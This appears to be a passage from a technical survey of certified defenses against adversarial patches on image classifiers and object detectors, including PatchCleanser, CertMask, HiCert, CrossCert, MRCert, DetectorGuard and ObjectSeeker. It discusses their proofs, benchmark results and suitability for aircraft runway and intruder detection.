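With a vision transformer and 36 masks, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch and labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly. The same transformer without a defense reached 84.8%, so PatchCleanser lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Smoothed ViT had certified about 38% of images and lowered clean accuracy by almost nine points.

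Xiang and colleagues also attacked the defended classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images. One attack reduced its accuracy to 77.2%, and a stronger one, with more steps and more patch positions, reduced it to 69.9%. Both figures are above the 63.6% certified accuracy on those images.

On one graphics card, defending the transformer with 36 masks increased its time per image from 17 to 672 milliseconds. With four masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

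An image loses its certificate if the classifier gets it wrong under even one pair of masks, so training the classifier on pictures with parts blanked out helps. This raised certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% for a ResNet, but only from 59.4% to 62.1% for the transformer. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) also keep PatchCleanser's certificate and change how they train the classifier.

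As with PatchGuard's window, overestimating the patch's size is safer than underestimating it, because overestimating hardly changes clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy only gradually. The defender can also leave the patch's shape open, but this lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues show that any rectangle covering at most 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel image fits inside one of six rectangles, which range from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5. For example, a patch 10 pixels high can be at most 50 wide, so it fits inside the 12 by 83 rectangle. With masks for all six, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares only. The lower figure is the relevant one for a flat sheet on the ground.

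Small objects are harder, and certified accuracy rose with the size of the object in the picture. The masks can cover a small object completely even when the patch cannot, because they are wider than the patch and there are two of them. In a 1,024-pixel frame with a 10-pixel patch, six masks per axis would each have to be 179 pixels wide. A distant runway 30 pixels wide would vanish under one of them, and no classifier could then report it. Shrinking the masks to 20 pixels would take 93 per axis, or 8,649 in all. (ObjectSeeker, which adapts masking to detectors, uses masks that hide everything on one side of a line.)

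### CertMask: one round instead of two

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without PatchCleanser's second round of masking. Its masks overlap so that at least $k$ of them cover each possible patch position, and the classifier labels each masked image once. If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label. If one class appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that class, on the reasoning that those must be the $k$ images in which a mask hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label. This takes $n$ classifier runs for $n$ masks, whereas PatchCleanser's worst case grows with $n^2$.

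On ImageNet, CertMask's reported certified accuracy against a 2% patch was 75.5% with a vision transformer, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's, with no loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNette, it was 99.0%, compared with 96.4% for PatchCleanser.

But the proof has a gap, because none of Lyu and colleagues' four theorems shows that counting labels gives the right answer once a mask covers the patch, and in general it does not. The theorems only establish when a mask hides a patch, how many masks are needed, and how close their layout comes to the minimum.

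Suppose there are 36 masks and $k$ is 6. In a picture of a runway, the attacker's patch makes the classifier return "field" in all 30 masked images where the patch is still visible. The count is six for "runway" and 30 for "field", and CertMask correctly returns "runway". In a picture of a field, the attacker's patch makes the classifier return "runway" in exactly six of the 30 masked images where the patch is still visible. The count is the same as before, so CertMask wrongly returns "runway". Before the attack, all 36 masked images of each picture may have received the same label.

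Looking at which six masks gave "runway" would not help, because the attacker can choose the six that cover some other spot in the picture. The labels from a single round are then identical in the two cases, so no rule based on them alone can get both right. PatchCleanser's second round can distinguish the two cases if both pictures are certified. In the picture of the field, combining any of the six masks with a second mask that hides the patch changes the label back to "field". A real patch might be unable to control the labels of 30 images so precisely, but a certificate has to hold against the worst case unless a proof rules it out.

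The extra coverage does not seem to supply the missing evidence either. When Lyu and colleagues used six identical copies of each mask, the transformer performed the same on ImageNet as with one copy, with 82.0% clean accuracy and 78.6% certified accuracy against a 3% patch. This is expected, because a copied mask only repeats a label.

The time saved also depends on the number of masks. CertMask's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for the setting used for a 2% patch. PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times on a picture where all labels agree, and otherwise has at most 666 different one-mask and two-mask images to try. Challenger masking already uses an amount of computation that grows with $n$, and its certificate is sound.

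### Recovery and alerts

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, so the label of a certified image stays correct despite any permitted patch. Certified alerting guarantees only that the defense raises a warning if the patch changes the label, not that it recovers the correct one. An attacker can exploit this by triggering a warning on every image, which leaves the system without a usable label. A landing system could accept that if it had another source of position, but not if the camera were its last remaining source.

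Alerting needs only one round of masks. The simplest rule, which goes back to the Minority Reports defense of 2020, is to warn whenever any masked image gets a different label from the unmasked one. An image is certified if all its masked versions get the correct label when there is no attack. If a patch then makes the unmasked label wrong, the version whose mask hides the patch still gets the correct label, so the two labels differ and the defense issues a warning.

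Because this condition is easier to meet, more images pass. With the same masks as PatchCleanser, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. That is very close to CertMask's 75.5%, which suggests that CertMask's figure is an alerting rate, because agreement under single masks is enough for a warning but not for recovery. Minority Reports can also be set to give fewer false warnings, but it then certifies fewer images. When Xiang and colleagues set it to a clean accuracy of about 84%, it and PatchCleanser each certified roughly 60%, so alerting had no advantage over recovery at that setting.

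False warnings are the main drawback of alerting, but a method that accepts more of them can certify more images. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) call an image consistent if all its masked versions get the correct label. The simple rule certifies only consistent images. Their method, HiCert, also certifies inconsistent ones, provided that the classifier's confidence in every wrong label is below a threshold $\tau$. In return, it warns when a masked image gets a different label from the unmasked one, or the same label with a confidence below $\tau$.

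The proof again uses the mask that covers the patch. If the masked image gets the correct label, that label differs from the attacker's wrong one, and HiCert warns. If it gets a wrong label, its confidence is below $\tau$, because the attacker cannot alter the masked image. HiCert then warns either because this label differs from the attacker's or because it matches with low confidence.

The table shows results on ImageNet with a 2% patch and a classifier that labels 82.5% of clean images correctly. False alerts are the share of those correctly labelled clean images that set off a warning. The last column gives the share of all images that are correctly labelled, certified and free of a warning when there is no attack.

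| Rule | Certified (%) | False alerts (%) | Correct, certified and no warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 69.3 | 16.0 | 69.3 |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 25.6 | 61.4 |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.6 | 80.0 | 30.9 | 57.0 |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.7 | 81.2 | 37.6 | 51.5 |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.9 | 82.4 | 83.4 | 13.7 |

At a threshold of 0.9, HiCert certifies almost every image that the classifier gets right, but it also warns about five in six of them when nothing is wrong. A system that always warned would have a perfect certified rate, so certified figures for alerting mean little without the false-alert ratio. The last column is probably the most useful one for an operator.

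There is still a case for the stricter rule. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues successfully attacked almost every image that simple agreement had failed to certify against a 2% patch, so a failed certificate in that test nearly always meant the image was vulnerable.

### A correct label without a warning

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) explains why adding warnings directly to PatchCleanser does not produce a system that recovers the label when it can and warns when it cannot. PatchCleanser mostly recovers a label after the first round has produced disagreement, and that disagreement also triggers the warning, so the system would warn about nearly every successful recovery.

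CrossCert instead runs two recovery defenses side by side, one based on masking and one on voting. It returns the masking defense's label and issues a warning if the voting defense's label differs. If both defenses have certified an image with the same label, no permitted patch can change either label, so the answer stays correct and no warning is issued. Zhou and colleagues call this an unwavering certificate. If the two labels match on the clean image but only one defense has certified it, a patch may change the other defense's label, but the labels then differ and CrossCert issues a warning.

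The full version also checks where a patch would have to be to mislead each defense, and which wrong label it would produce. If no single patch position could push both defenses to the same wrong label, the image gets an alerting certificate even if neither defense certifies it alone. CrossCert's alerting certificates covered 64.8% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, slightly less than simple agreement. Unwavering certificates covered at most 44.7% of images on ImageNet and 78.8% on CIFAR-10. They require both defenses to succeed, so the weaker voting defense limits how many images can receive one.

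### Images that already carry a patch

All these certificates are computed from clean images. In flight, one could instead run PatchCleanser's test on the incoming image, to check whether its label stays the same under every pair of masks. But if a patch has changed the label of a certified image, masking the patch restores the original label. Every image successfully attacked in this way therefore fails the test, so it gets no certificate when one would be most useful.

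*MRCert* gets around this by using up to four masks at once. An incoming image may already contain one patch, and a proof about it has to allow for another. MRCert looks for explanations in order:

1. If every pair of masks leaves the label unchanged, it returns that label.
2. If not, it looks for one mask whose label survives the addition of any two more, which suggests that this mask has hidden a single patch.
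3. If there is none, it looks for two masks whose joint label survives any two more, as it would if there were two patches.
4. If that also fails, it returns the unmasked label.

Certifying the label requires one more mask than computing it. In the first case, the label must stay the same under any three masks. In the second, at least one mask must give a label that stays the same when any three more masks are added. No certificate is available in the other two cases.

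In a test on 500 ImageNet images with patches from a real attack, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% of the images that fooled the unprotected classifier when the patch was 16 pixels wide, and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, an earlier masking defense, certified none of them, as expected from the argument above.

Under the stricter conditions, MRCert certifies fewer clean images. Against a 32-pixel patch, it certified 39.5% of them, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE, though clean accuracy was about the same. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

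Such a certificate guarantees that the label is the one the system would have given without the patch, assuming the input contains at most one patch. If the classifier would have mislabelled the clean scene, the system can certify the wrong label.

### From one label to several

PatchCleanser, CertMask, HiCert, CrossCert and MRCert all classify whole images. PatchDEMUX (2025) comes closest to detection because it certifies which classes are present in an image that may contain several. It splits the task into a yes-or-no question for each class ("Is there an aircraft?", "Is there a runway?") and applies a single-label defense such as PatchCleanser to each.

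Counting the certified answers one class at a time is too pessimistic when there is only one patch. Suppose the "runway" answer is vulnerable only to a patch in the lower left, and the "aircraft" answer only to a patch in the upper right. Counting separately would treat both answers as uncertified, but one small patch cannot be in both places. PatchDEMUX therefore also checks each patch position, counts the answers that could fail there, and uses the worst position for its guarantee. This tighter count does not hold if the attacker has two patches.

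A certified "yes" for "aircraft" does not establish where the aircraft is or how many there are. If a patch hides one of two intruders, "yes" is still correct and the certificate remains valid, even though the system fails to detect the hidden aircraft.

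## From classifier to detector: DetectorGuard

A detector may have to find several objects in one image. Sliding a certified classifier over the image and reporting an object wherever it finds one works poorly for two reasons. First, labels at neighbouring positions do not determine an object's edges, so a proof about the labels does not cover the bounding boxes. Second, the classifier's mistakes add up because it makes a decision at every position. With the settings described below, a 416-by-416-pixel image has 1,681 overlapping windows. A classifier that mistook background for an object in 1% of them would produce about 17 false detections per image, and the certified classifiers of 2021 had much higher error rates.

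Xiang and Mittal presented DetectorGuard as the first certified defense for detectors against hiding attacks. It uses an ordinary detector to draw bounding boxes and a certified classifier only to mark roughly where objects seem to be. If the classifier marks an area where the detector found nothing, the system raises an alert.

### Marking where objects seem to be

An ordinary detector (YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN in the original tests) processes the image. Separately, a BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields and a stride of 8 turns the image into a 48-by-48 grid of features. Each feature produces a score for every class, including "background", and DetectorGuard sets negative scores to zero.

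A window of 8 by 8 features then slides over the grid one step at a time. At each position, the classifier combines the scores of the 64 features into one score per class and adds these scores to all 64 grid points in the window. A point in the middle of the grid lies in 64 overlapping windows, so its total for each class is the sum of 64 scores.

For each point, DetectorGuard takes the highest total among the classes other than "background" and marks the point if that total exceeds a threshold. On VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 classes, the threshold is 32 × 64 = 2,048, or an average of 32 per window.

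These steps deal with two of the classifier's three kinds of error. Confusing a bicycle with a motorbike no longer matters, because the map does not record which class had the highest total. The threshold removes most of the weaker false marks on background. The classifier can still miss an object, but this does no harm on clean images because of how DetectorGuard uses the map.

### Comparing the map with the boxes

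DetectorGuard erases all the marked points inside each of the ordinary detector's boxes, because the detector has already reported an object there. It then searches the remaining marks for a dense cluster, using a standard method called DBSCAN. A cluster needs a point with at least 24 marked points within three grid steps. Only 29 grid points are that close, counting the point itself, so the marks must form an almost solid blob, and a few scattered false marks don't count as a cluster.

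There are three possible outcomes at any place in the image:

- In a match, the detector has returned a box and the map has marks inside it. DetectorGuard keeps the detector's box and label.
- In a malicious mismatch, the map has a dense cluster of marks but no box explains it. DetectorGuard raises an alert and returns no boxes for the image.
- In a benign mismatch, the detector has returned a box but the map has no marks there. DetectorGuard keeps the box and raises no alert.

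A hiding attack that fooled the detector but not the certified classifier would leave marks without a box. A box without marks usually means that the classifier has missed a real object. It is not evidence of hiding, since the detector has found something there, and the classifier misses objects so often that an alert each time would make the system useless. The box could also be a false one created by a patch, but DetectorGuard is not designed to stop that attack. Because DetectorGuard trusts the detector in these cases, it can tolerate a weak classifier, and its AP on clean images was within one percentage point of the undefended detector's.

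### The proof

To hide an object from DetectorGuard, an attacker has to remove both the detector's box and the marks on the map. The proof assumes that the patch can make the ordinary detector return any output, so the guarantee depends only on the map.

The worst a patch can do to the map is push every class score within its reach down to zero, the lowest value that DetectorGuard allows. Higher scores would only add marks, and a high score for "background" has no effect because the map ignores that class. The certification procedure uses the clean image and the object's labelled box:

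1. Run DetectorGuard on the clean image, and stop if it misses the object or raises a false alert.
2. Choose a patch position and set the scores of every feature the patch can reach to zero. By the receptive-field bound, a 32-pixel patch reaches at most 64 features.
3. Rebuild the map from the remaining scores.
4. Check that the marks inside the object's box still contain a dense cluster.
5. Repeat this for every patch position, and certify the object only if a cluster survives each time.

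A 32-pixel patch has about 148,000 possible positions in a 416-pixel image, but many of them affect the same features, so about 1,600 checks cover them all.

The map under a real attack has at least the marks that survive in this worst case, and extra marks cannot break up a cluster. So if no detector box overlaps the cluster, it stays unexplained and DetectorGuard raises an alert. If a box does overlap it, the system has detected part of the object.

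A large object can survive this test because the windows overlap. Suppose a dog fills much of the picture, every feature on it gives "dog" a score of 1, and each window adds up its scores. A point well inside the dog lies in 64 windows that each total 64, so its own total is 4,096, twice the threshold. When a 32-pixel patch sets a block of 8 by 8 features to zero, points near the middle of the block lose more than half of their total, but points near its edges lose less. This leaves a hole of only 4 by 4 unmarked points, surrounded by many marked ones.

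Weaker evidence makes the hole much larger. If each feature scores 0.6 instead of 1, the clean total is 2,458, still above the threshold, but the same patch leaves a hole of 148 points. An object that the classifier barely recognises can therefore lose its certificate even when the object is much bigger than the patch.

### How many objects it certifies

Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard on 500 images each from VOC, COCO and KITTI. COCO has 80 object classes in everyday scenes, while KITTI has three (cars, pedestrians and cyclists) in street scenes filmed from a car. The attacker could place one 32-by-32-pixel patch, about 0.6% of the image, at any position.

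In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang and colleagues later re-evaluated DetectorGuard using its official code, a newer detector (YOLOR) and a larger square patch covering 1% of the image. Both tests fixed recall on clean images at 80% for VOC and KITTI and 60% for COCO. The table gives certified recall in percent.

| Benchmark | Test | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Original, YOLOv4, 0.6% patch | 24.6 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
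| VOC | Re-evaluation, YOLOR, 1% patch | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| COCO | Original, YOLOv4, 0.6% patch | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| COCO | Re-evaluation, YOLOR, 1% patch | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| KITTI | Original, YOLOv4, 0.6% patch | 30.6 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| KITTI | Re-evaluation, YOLOR, 1% patch | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

The re-evaluation gave higher figures on VOC and COCO despite the larger patch. The two tests used different detectors and different definitions of "far" and "close", so the table does not show the effect of patch size.

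The over-patch column matters most if the attacker can put a patch anywhere. In the re-evaluation, DetectorGuard certified about one object in eight on VOC and one in 140 on KITTI. Of the three benchmarks, KITTI is the closest to the view from a forward-facing aircraft camera. Xiang and Mittal point out that these figures are pessimistic, because an object fails certification if even one patch position might work, while a real attacker may have access to only a few. Even so, in their survey of the field, Xiang and colleagues rate DetectorGuard's robustness as "Low".

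The main weakness is the classifier. In the original test, a far-patch was at least eight grid steps from the object, so a window eight features wide could hardly include both. The far-patch figure is therefore roughly the share of objects that the map marks densely enough when there is no attack. Even when Xiang and Mittal simulated a perfect ordinary detector, one that finds every object in clean images, far-patch certified recall on VOC was only 28.6%, so the classifier failed to produce a usable cluster for about 70% of the objects even with the patch too far away to interfere.

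Other results support this explanation. Replacing YOLOR with a detector based on the Swin transformer changed the re-evaluation's figures by at most 2.3 percentage points. Reducing the patch from 32 to 8 pixels on a side, a sixteenth of the area, raised certified recall on VOC by only 2.0 points for close-patches and 2.8 for over-patches. The gain was small partly because the receptive field still lets an 8-pixel patch affect 25 features, compared with 64 for a 32-pixel patch.

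Xiang and Mittal expected DetectorGuard to improve as certified classifiers improved. But its map depends on classifying many windows from one shared grid of features, each with a small receptive field. PatchCleanser, the much stronger classifier that followed, has no such grid and would have to rerun its masks for each window. A stronger method of combining features does not necessarily help either. When Xiang and Mittal replaced the clipped scores with PatchGuard's window deletion, over-patch certified recall on VOC fell from 8.3% to 4.7%, because the proof must then assume a lower worst-case score.

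### Why small objects fare worst

Certified recall rose with object size across the 20 VOC classes. For dogs, which tend to fill much of the picture, it was about 60% against close-patches, roughly three times the average for all classes. Most objects are much smaller. In the original tests, 15% of the objects in VOC and about 45% of those in COCO and KITTI were smaller in area than the 32-pixel patch. An over-patch can often cover such an object completely.

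Small objects are also at a disadvantage when the patch is elsewhere. A window of 8 by 8 features covers a square 89 pixels wide, so most of what it contains around a small object is background. If an object is 32 pixels wide and each of the 64 features whose receptive fields include any part of it scores 1, as with the dog, only 16 grid points exceed the threshold, fewer than the 24 needed for a cluster. Evidence that was ample for the dog is therefore too weak for this object, even without a patch. In practice the evidence is likely to be weaker, because many of those receptive fields include only a sliver of the object.

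Lowering the threshold or accepting smaller clusters would certify more small objects but also cause more false alerts. Xiang and Mittal argue that low certified recall for small objects is tolerable because missing a large object nearby is much more serious than missing a small one far away. That is reasonable for a car, which can stop within a short distance, but it works poorly for collision avoidance, where the pilot or autopilot needs the warning while the intruder is still small in the image.

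### What the certificate promises

For a certified object, DetectorGuard guarantees that it will either detect part of the object or raise an alert. Any overlap with the object counts as detecting part of it (an IoA above zero), and Xiang and colleagues note that the design cannot certify a higher threshold.

An attacker can exploit this with a patch that hides the runway but makes the ordinary detector return one box covering the whole image. That box contains every mark on the map, so DetectorGuard erases them all and raises no alert. The box also contains the runway, so the guarantee holds, although the output doesn't show where the runway is.

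Xiang and colleagues use the same loophole to show that detection and alerting differ little under this definition. DetectorGuard could replace each alert with image-sized boxes, one for each class, without changing its certified recall.

The guarantee is also slightly weaker at the edges of a box, because DetectorGuard compares boxes and marks on the feature grid, not pixel by pixel. It assigns to each box every feature computed from any of the box's pixels. A box that ends less than 32 pixels short of an object can therefore share features with it and erase some of its marks without touching it. This makes little difference for a large object, but a box beside an aircraft 10 pixels wide could erase nearly all of the aircraft's marks.

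The guarantee does not cover the class either, because the map does not record it. A patch could turn a "pedestrian" box into a "car" box, and the new box would still explain the marks on the map. This matters for a detector that must tell aircraft from birds, but not for one whose only class is "runway".

Xiang and Mittal defend the partial guarantee by arguing that a patch may leave only a small part of the object visible, and that detecting part of a pedestrian is enough for a car to brake. An intruder aircraft's rough position may also be enough to start a turn. But a landing system needs the runway's corners, and a box that only overlaps the runway may not contain them.

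## Detecting on half-images: ObjectSeeker

DetectorGuard's weak point was its certified classifier, which failed to mark most objects even when the patch was far away. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, uses no classifier. It runs an ordinary detector many times on the same picture, each time blacking out everything on one side of a straight line. If the patch is on the blacked-out side and enough of the object is on the other, the detector receives only clean pixels and will usually find the object. ObjectSeeker then combines the boxes from all these runs in a way that prevents an attacker from removing the correct ones.

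### Cutting the picture with lines

ObjectSeeker draws $k$ vertical and $k$ horizontal lines at equal spacing. In an image $W$ pixels wide, the vertical lines are at columns

$$x_t = t\left\lceil \frac{W}{k+1} \right\rceil, \qquad t = 1, \dots, k,$$

and the horizontal lines follow the same formula with the image's height. Each line gives two masked images, one for each hidden side, so there are $4k$ in all. The default is $k = 30$, which means 120 masked images plus the original.

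In a 1,024-pixel frame, 30 vertical lines are 34 pixels apart, at columns 34, 68 and so on up to 1,020. If a patch covers columns 500 to 601, the nearest lines are at column 476 on its left and column 612 on its right. Hiding everything from column 476 onwards leaves a patch-free left part, and hiding everything before column 612 leaves a patch-free right part. Both are missing a strip 136 pixels wide, but the horizontal lines give two more patch-free half-images, one above the patch and one below. Together, the four half-images show the whole picture except for a block slightly larger than the patch.

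ObjectSeeker's mask layout does not depend on the patch. Each mask extends to the edge of the picture, so it covers any patch that lies entirely on the hidden side, whatever its size or shape. The patch's size and shape only determine which lines miss it. PatchCleanser's masks have to be wider than the patch, so its designer must assume a patch size, and a larger patch will stick out from under every mask. ObjectSeeker's defended detector runs with the same settings whatever the patch size. Zheng and colleagues write that ObjectSeeker requires explicit limits on patch size, but this is true only of certification, which has to state what attacks it covers.

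Half-images also suit small objects better than PatchCleanser's masks, which can cover a distant runway even when the patch is somewhere else. If the patch isn't too close to the runway, a line can pass between them, so that one half shows the whole runway without the patch. A different line can separate another object in the same picture from the patch, so no single mask has to preserve every object.

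### Combining the boxes

Xiang and colleagues call the boxes from the original picture base boxes and those from the half-images masked boxes. Returning all of them would be safe, since an attacker could not remove the ones found on patch-free half-images. But a clean photograph of one motorbike could then produce dozens of boxes, some around the front wheel and some around the back, and precision would be very low. ObjectSeeker reduces the duplicates in two steps:

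1. It drops a masked box if a base box with the same label covers more than a fraction $\tau$ of it. The default is $\tau = 0.6$.
2. It groups the remaining masked boxes with DBSCAN, linking two boxes of the same class if one covers more than 90% of the other. Each group becomes one box that covers all its members.

The output is the base boxes plus the merged boxes. The first step measures overlap by IoA rather than IoU because many masked boxes cover only part of an object. A box around a motorbike's front wheel, for example, would have a low IoU with a box around the whole motorbike.

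On a clean picture, the base boxes usually cover the same objects as the masked boxes, so ObjectSeeker discards the masked boxes and returns the ordinary detector's output. AP falls by only about one percentage point. If a patch makes the motorbike's base box vanish, no base box removes the masked boxes from the patch-free half-images, so ObjectSeeker merges them into a new detection.

Masked boxes also have to meet a higher confidence threshold than base boxes. For YOLOR on VOC, if the threshold for base boxes is $c$, the threshold for masked boxes is the larger of 0.8 and $c + 0.8(1 - c)$. With $c = 0.3$, for example, a masked box needs a confidence of 0.86. A lower threshold would allow more certificates but also more false boxes.

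### The proof

Take an object with true box $b_{gt}$ and one position of the patch. The certification procedure looks at the half-images of the clean picture in which that patch would be hidden. It searches them for a box $b_m$ that has the right label and satisfies

$$\frac{|b_m|\,\tau - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|} > T.$$

The bars stand for area, $b_m \setminus b_{gt}$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the true box, and $T$ is the share of the object that the final detection must cover. If such a box exists, no pattern in the patch can hide the object. The argument has three steps.

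1. As in PatchCleanser's proof, hiding the patch makes the clean and attacked pictures identical, so the detector finds $b_m$ in either case. The proof lets the attacker choose all the base boxes, and all the masked boxes from half-images where the patch is visible.
2. Suppose the attacker creates a base box that removes $b_m$. That base box must cover more than $|b_m|\tau$ pixels of $b_m$. At most $|b_m \setminus b_{gt}|$ of them lie outside the object, so more than $|b_m|\tau - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|$ lie on it. The base box therefore covers more than $T$ of the object. ObjectSeeker always returns base boxes, so the object still has a detection.
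3. Suppose no base box removes $b_m$. The area of $b_m$ on the object is $|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|$, which is at least as large as the bound, because $\tau$ is at most 1. Merging can only make the box larger, so the merged box also covers more than $T$ of the object.

The removal step compares only boxes with the same label, so the surviving detection also has the right class.

The procedure repeats the search for every permitted patch position and certifies the object only if the search succeeds each time. The half-images are the same for every position, so the detector needs to run only once on each. The rest of the computation is comparing boxes.

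When $T = 0$, the condition reduces to $|b_m \setminus b_{gt}| < \tau|b_m|$. With $\tau = 0.6$, more than 40% of the found box must lie on the object. A smaller $\tau$ would remove more duplicates but make this requirement stricter. At $\tau = 0.4$, more than 60% of the found box would have to lie on the object.

For a numerical example, take a runway whose true box covers columns 400 to 699 and rows 500 to 599, an area of 30,000 pixels. The patch covers columns 500 to 601, as before, and rows 490 to 591. Horizontal lines do not help, because the nearest ones that miss the patch, at rows 476 and 612, also miss the runway. But the half-image to the right of column 612 shows the runway's last 88 columns. Suppose the detector finds a box there that covers columns 612 to 731 and the same rows as the runway. Its area is 12,000 pixels, of which 8,800 are on the runway and 3,200 are not. The bound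 is

$$\frac{12{,}000 \times 0.6 - 3{,}200}{30{,}000} = \frac{4{,}000}{30{,}000} \approx 0.13,$$

so the box passes at $T = 0$. To remove it, the attacker would need a base box that covers more than 7,200 of its pixels. Even if that base box takes in all 3,200 pixels beyond the end of the runway, it must include more than 4,000 on the runway, so it still detects 13% of the runway.

A looser box would fail. If the detector's box covered columns 612 to 861, only 8,800 of its 25,000 pixels (35%) would be on the runway. The attacker could then create a base box over the other 16,200 pixels. This base box would not touch the runway, but it would cover 65% of the detector's box, enough to remove it.

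### How large the object must be

The test has to succeed for every patch position, but two passing boxes can be enough. Suppose the half-image to the left of column 476, which shows only the runway's first 76 columns, also gives a box that passes. The two half-images are 136 pixels apart, so a patch 102 pixels wide cannot touch both. At least one of them is clean wherever the patch is, so the runway is certified.

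The same reasoning gives a general rule for a single square patch that may be anywhere in the picture. The rule uses the smallest half-image from each of the four directions that still gives a passing box. The object is certified if the left and right half-images are too far apart for the patch to touch both, or if the top and bottom ones are. If neither pair is far enough apart, some patch position touches all four half-images, and the test fails there.

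This sets a minimum object size, because each of the two opposite half-images must contain a recognisable part of the object. The object therefore has to be longer than the patch in at least one direction, with enough showing at both ends to be recognised. A detector might occasionally guess that an object is there from its surroundings alone, but that is a poor basis for a certificate. With a 1% patch in a 1,024-pixel frame, an object less than about 102 pixels in both width and height has almost no chance of being certified if the patch may be anywhere. It can still be certified if the patch has to stay away from it.

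### Results on three benchmarks

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with YOLOR and with Mask R-CNN built on a Swin transformer. The attacker could use one square patch covering 1% of the image. The settings were $k = 30$, $\tau = 0.6$ and $T = 0$, with clean recall fixed at the same levels as in the DetectorGuard tests. The table gives certified recall in percent for the version that also guarantees the object's class.

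| Benchmark | Detector | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC | Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| COCO | YOLOR | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO | Swin | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| KITTI | YOLOR | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| KITTI | Swin | 68.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |

These figures are much higher than DetectorGuard's. The fairest comparison uses the version of ObjectSeeker that ignores the class, as DetectorGuard does. With YOLOR, this version's over-patch certified recall was 21.5% against DetectorGuard's 12.0% on VOC, 18.1% against 3.0% on COCO, and 10.3% against 0.7% on KITTI. ObjectSeeker also avoids false alerts because it doesn't raise alerts at all.

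With YOLOR, guaranteeing the class lowered certified recall by about three percentage points on VOC and COCO, but by at most 0.3 points on KITTI, which has only three classes. Xiang and colleagues explain that a detector may confuse similar classes, such as a motorbike and a bicycle, when part of the object is hidden. A detector whose only class is "runway" would avoid this loss.

On KITTI, YOLOR's certified recall against far-patches is higher than its 80% clean recall. This is possible because an object counts towards clean recall only if a box has an IoU above 0.5 with it, whereas the certificate at $T = 0$ requires only some overlap. A car with a badly placed box can therefore count towards certified recall but not clean recall.

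The choice of detector matters more than it did for DetectorGuard. Against far-patches on KITTI, YOLOR is more than 13 points ahead of Swin, but on VOC it is 9 points behind. Better detectors may therefore give better certificates. Xiang and colleagues used detectors with no special training, so training them on partly hidden images might also help, as it did for PatchCleanser's classifiers.

A far-patch is more than 10% of the picture away from the object, and the lines are only about 3% apart, so some half-image always shows the whole object without the patch. With YOLOR, 41% of VOC objects still had no certificate against far-patches. The 80% clean recall explains about half of these. The higher confidence threshold and the loss of background that helps the detector recognise the object probably explain the rest.

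With a close-patch, the nearest usable line may cut into the object. Suppose a patch in the 1,024-pixel frame ends at column 579, and a runway 30 pixels wide starts at column 580 in the same rows. The next line is at column 612, so the mask that hides the patch also hides the whole runway. An over-patch is even harder to handle because it covers part of the object.

Certified recall also depends on clean recall, the share of objects the detector finds in clean pictures. On VOC, certified recall rose steadily as Xiang and colleagues lowered the detector's confidence threshold to increase clean recall. On COCO, certified recall stopped rising once clean recall passed 70%, because the threshold for masked boxes had reached its minimum of 0.7.

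### More lines, larger patches and other shapes

Using more lines helps because it reduces the extra area that ObjectSeeker hides around the patch. For the 102-pixel patch in a 1,024-pixel frame, the hidden strip is 188 or 282 pixels wide with ten lines per axis, at most 136 with thirty, and still 110 or 121 with a hundred. This fits what Xiang and colleagues found on VOC, where certified recall rose gradually with $k$ but hardly changed above 30. Ten lines may be enough for patches that do not touch the object. One test with $k = 10$ gave a certified recall of 58.8%, almost the same as the far-patch figure with 30 lines.

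That choice of $k$ suits the objects in the benchmark, but an intruder aircraft 10 pixels wide is much smaller than the 34-pixel gap between lines. If a patch were beside the aircraft but not touching it, every mask that covered the whole patch could also hide the aircraft. Reducing the gap to 6 pixels would take about 170 lines per axis, or about 680 masked images. The detector would also have to recognise the aircraft with most of its surroundings on one side blacked out.

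Certified recall also depends on image resolution. In the test with ten lines, shrinking the input from 1,280 to 640 pixels lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but at 320 pixels it fell to 41.2%. An operator can therefore save computing time by using smaller images, but if the images are shrunk too far, many objects become too small for the detector to recognise.

Larger patches lower certified recall only if they can touch the object. When Xiang and colleagues increased the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, over-patch certified recall gradually fell, but close-patch and far-patch recall barely changed. This is because when a patch lies to the right of a runway, masking everything to the right of a line between them removes the whole patch, however far right it extends. The same 30 lines worked for every patch size.

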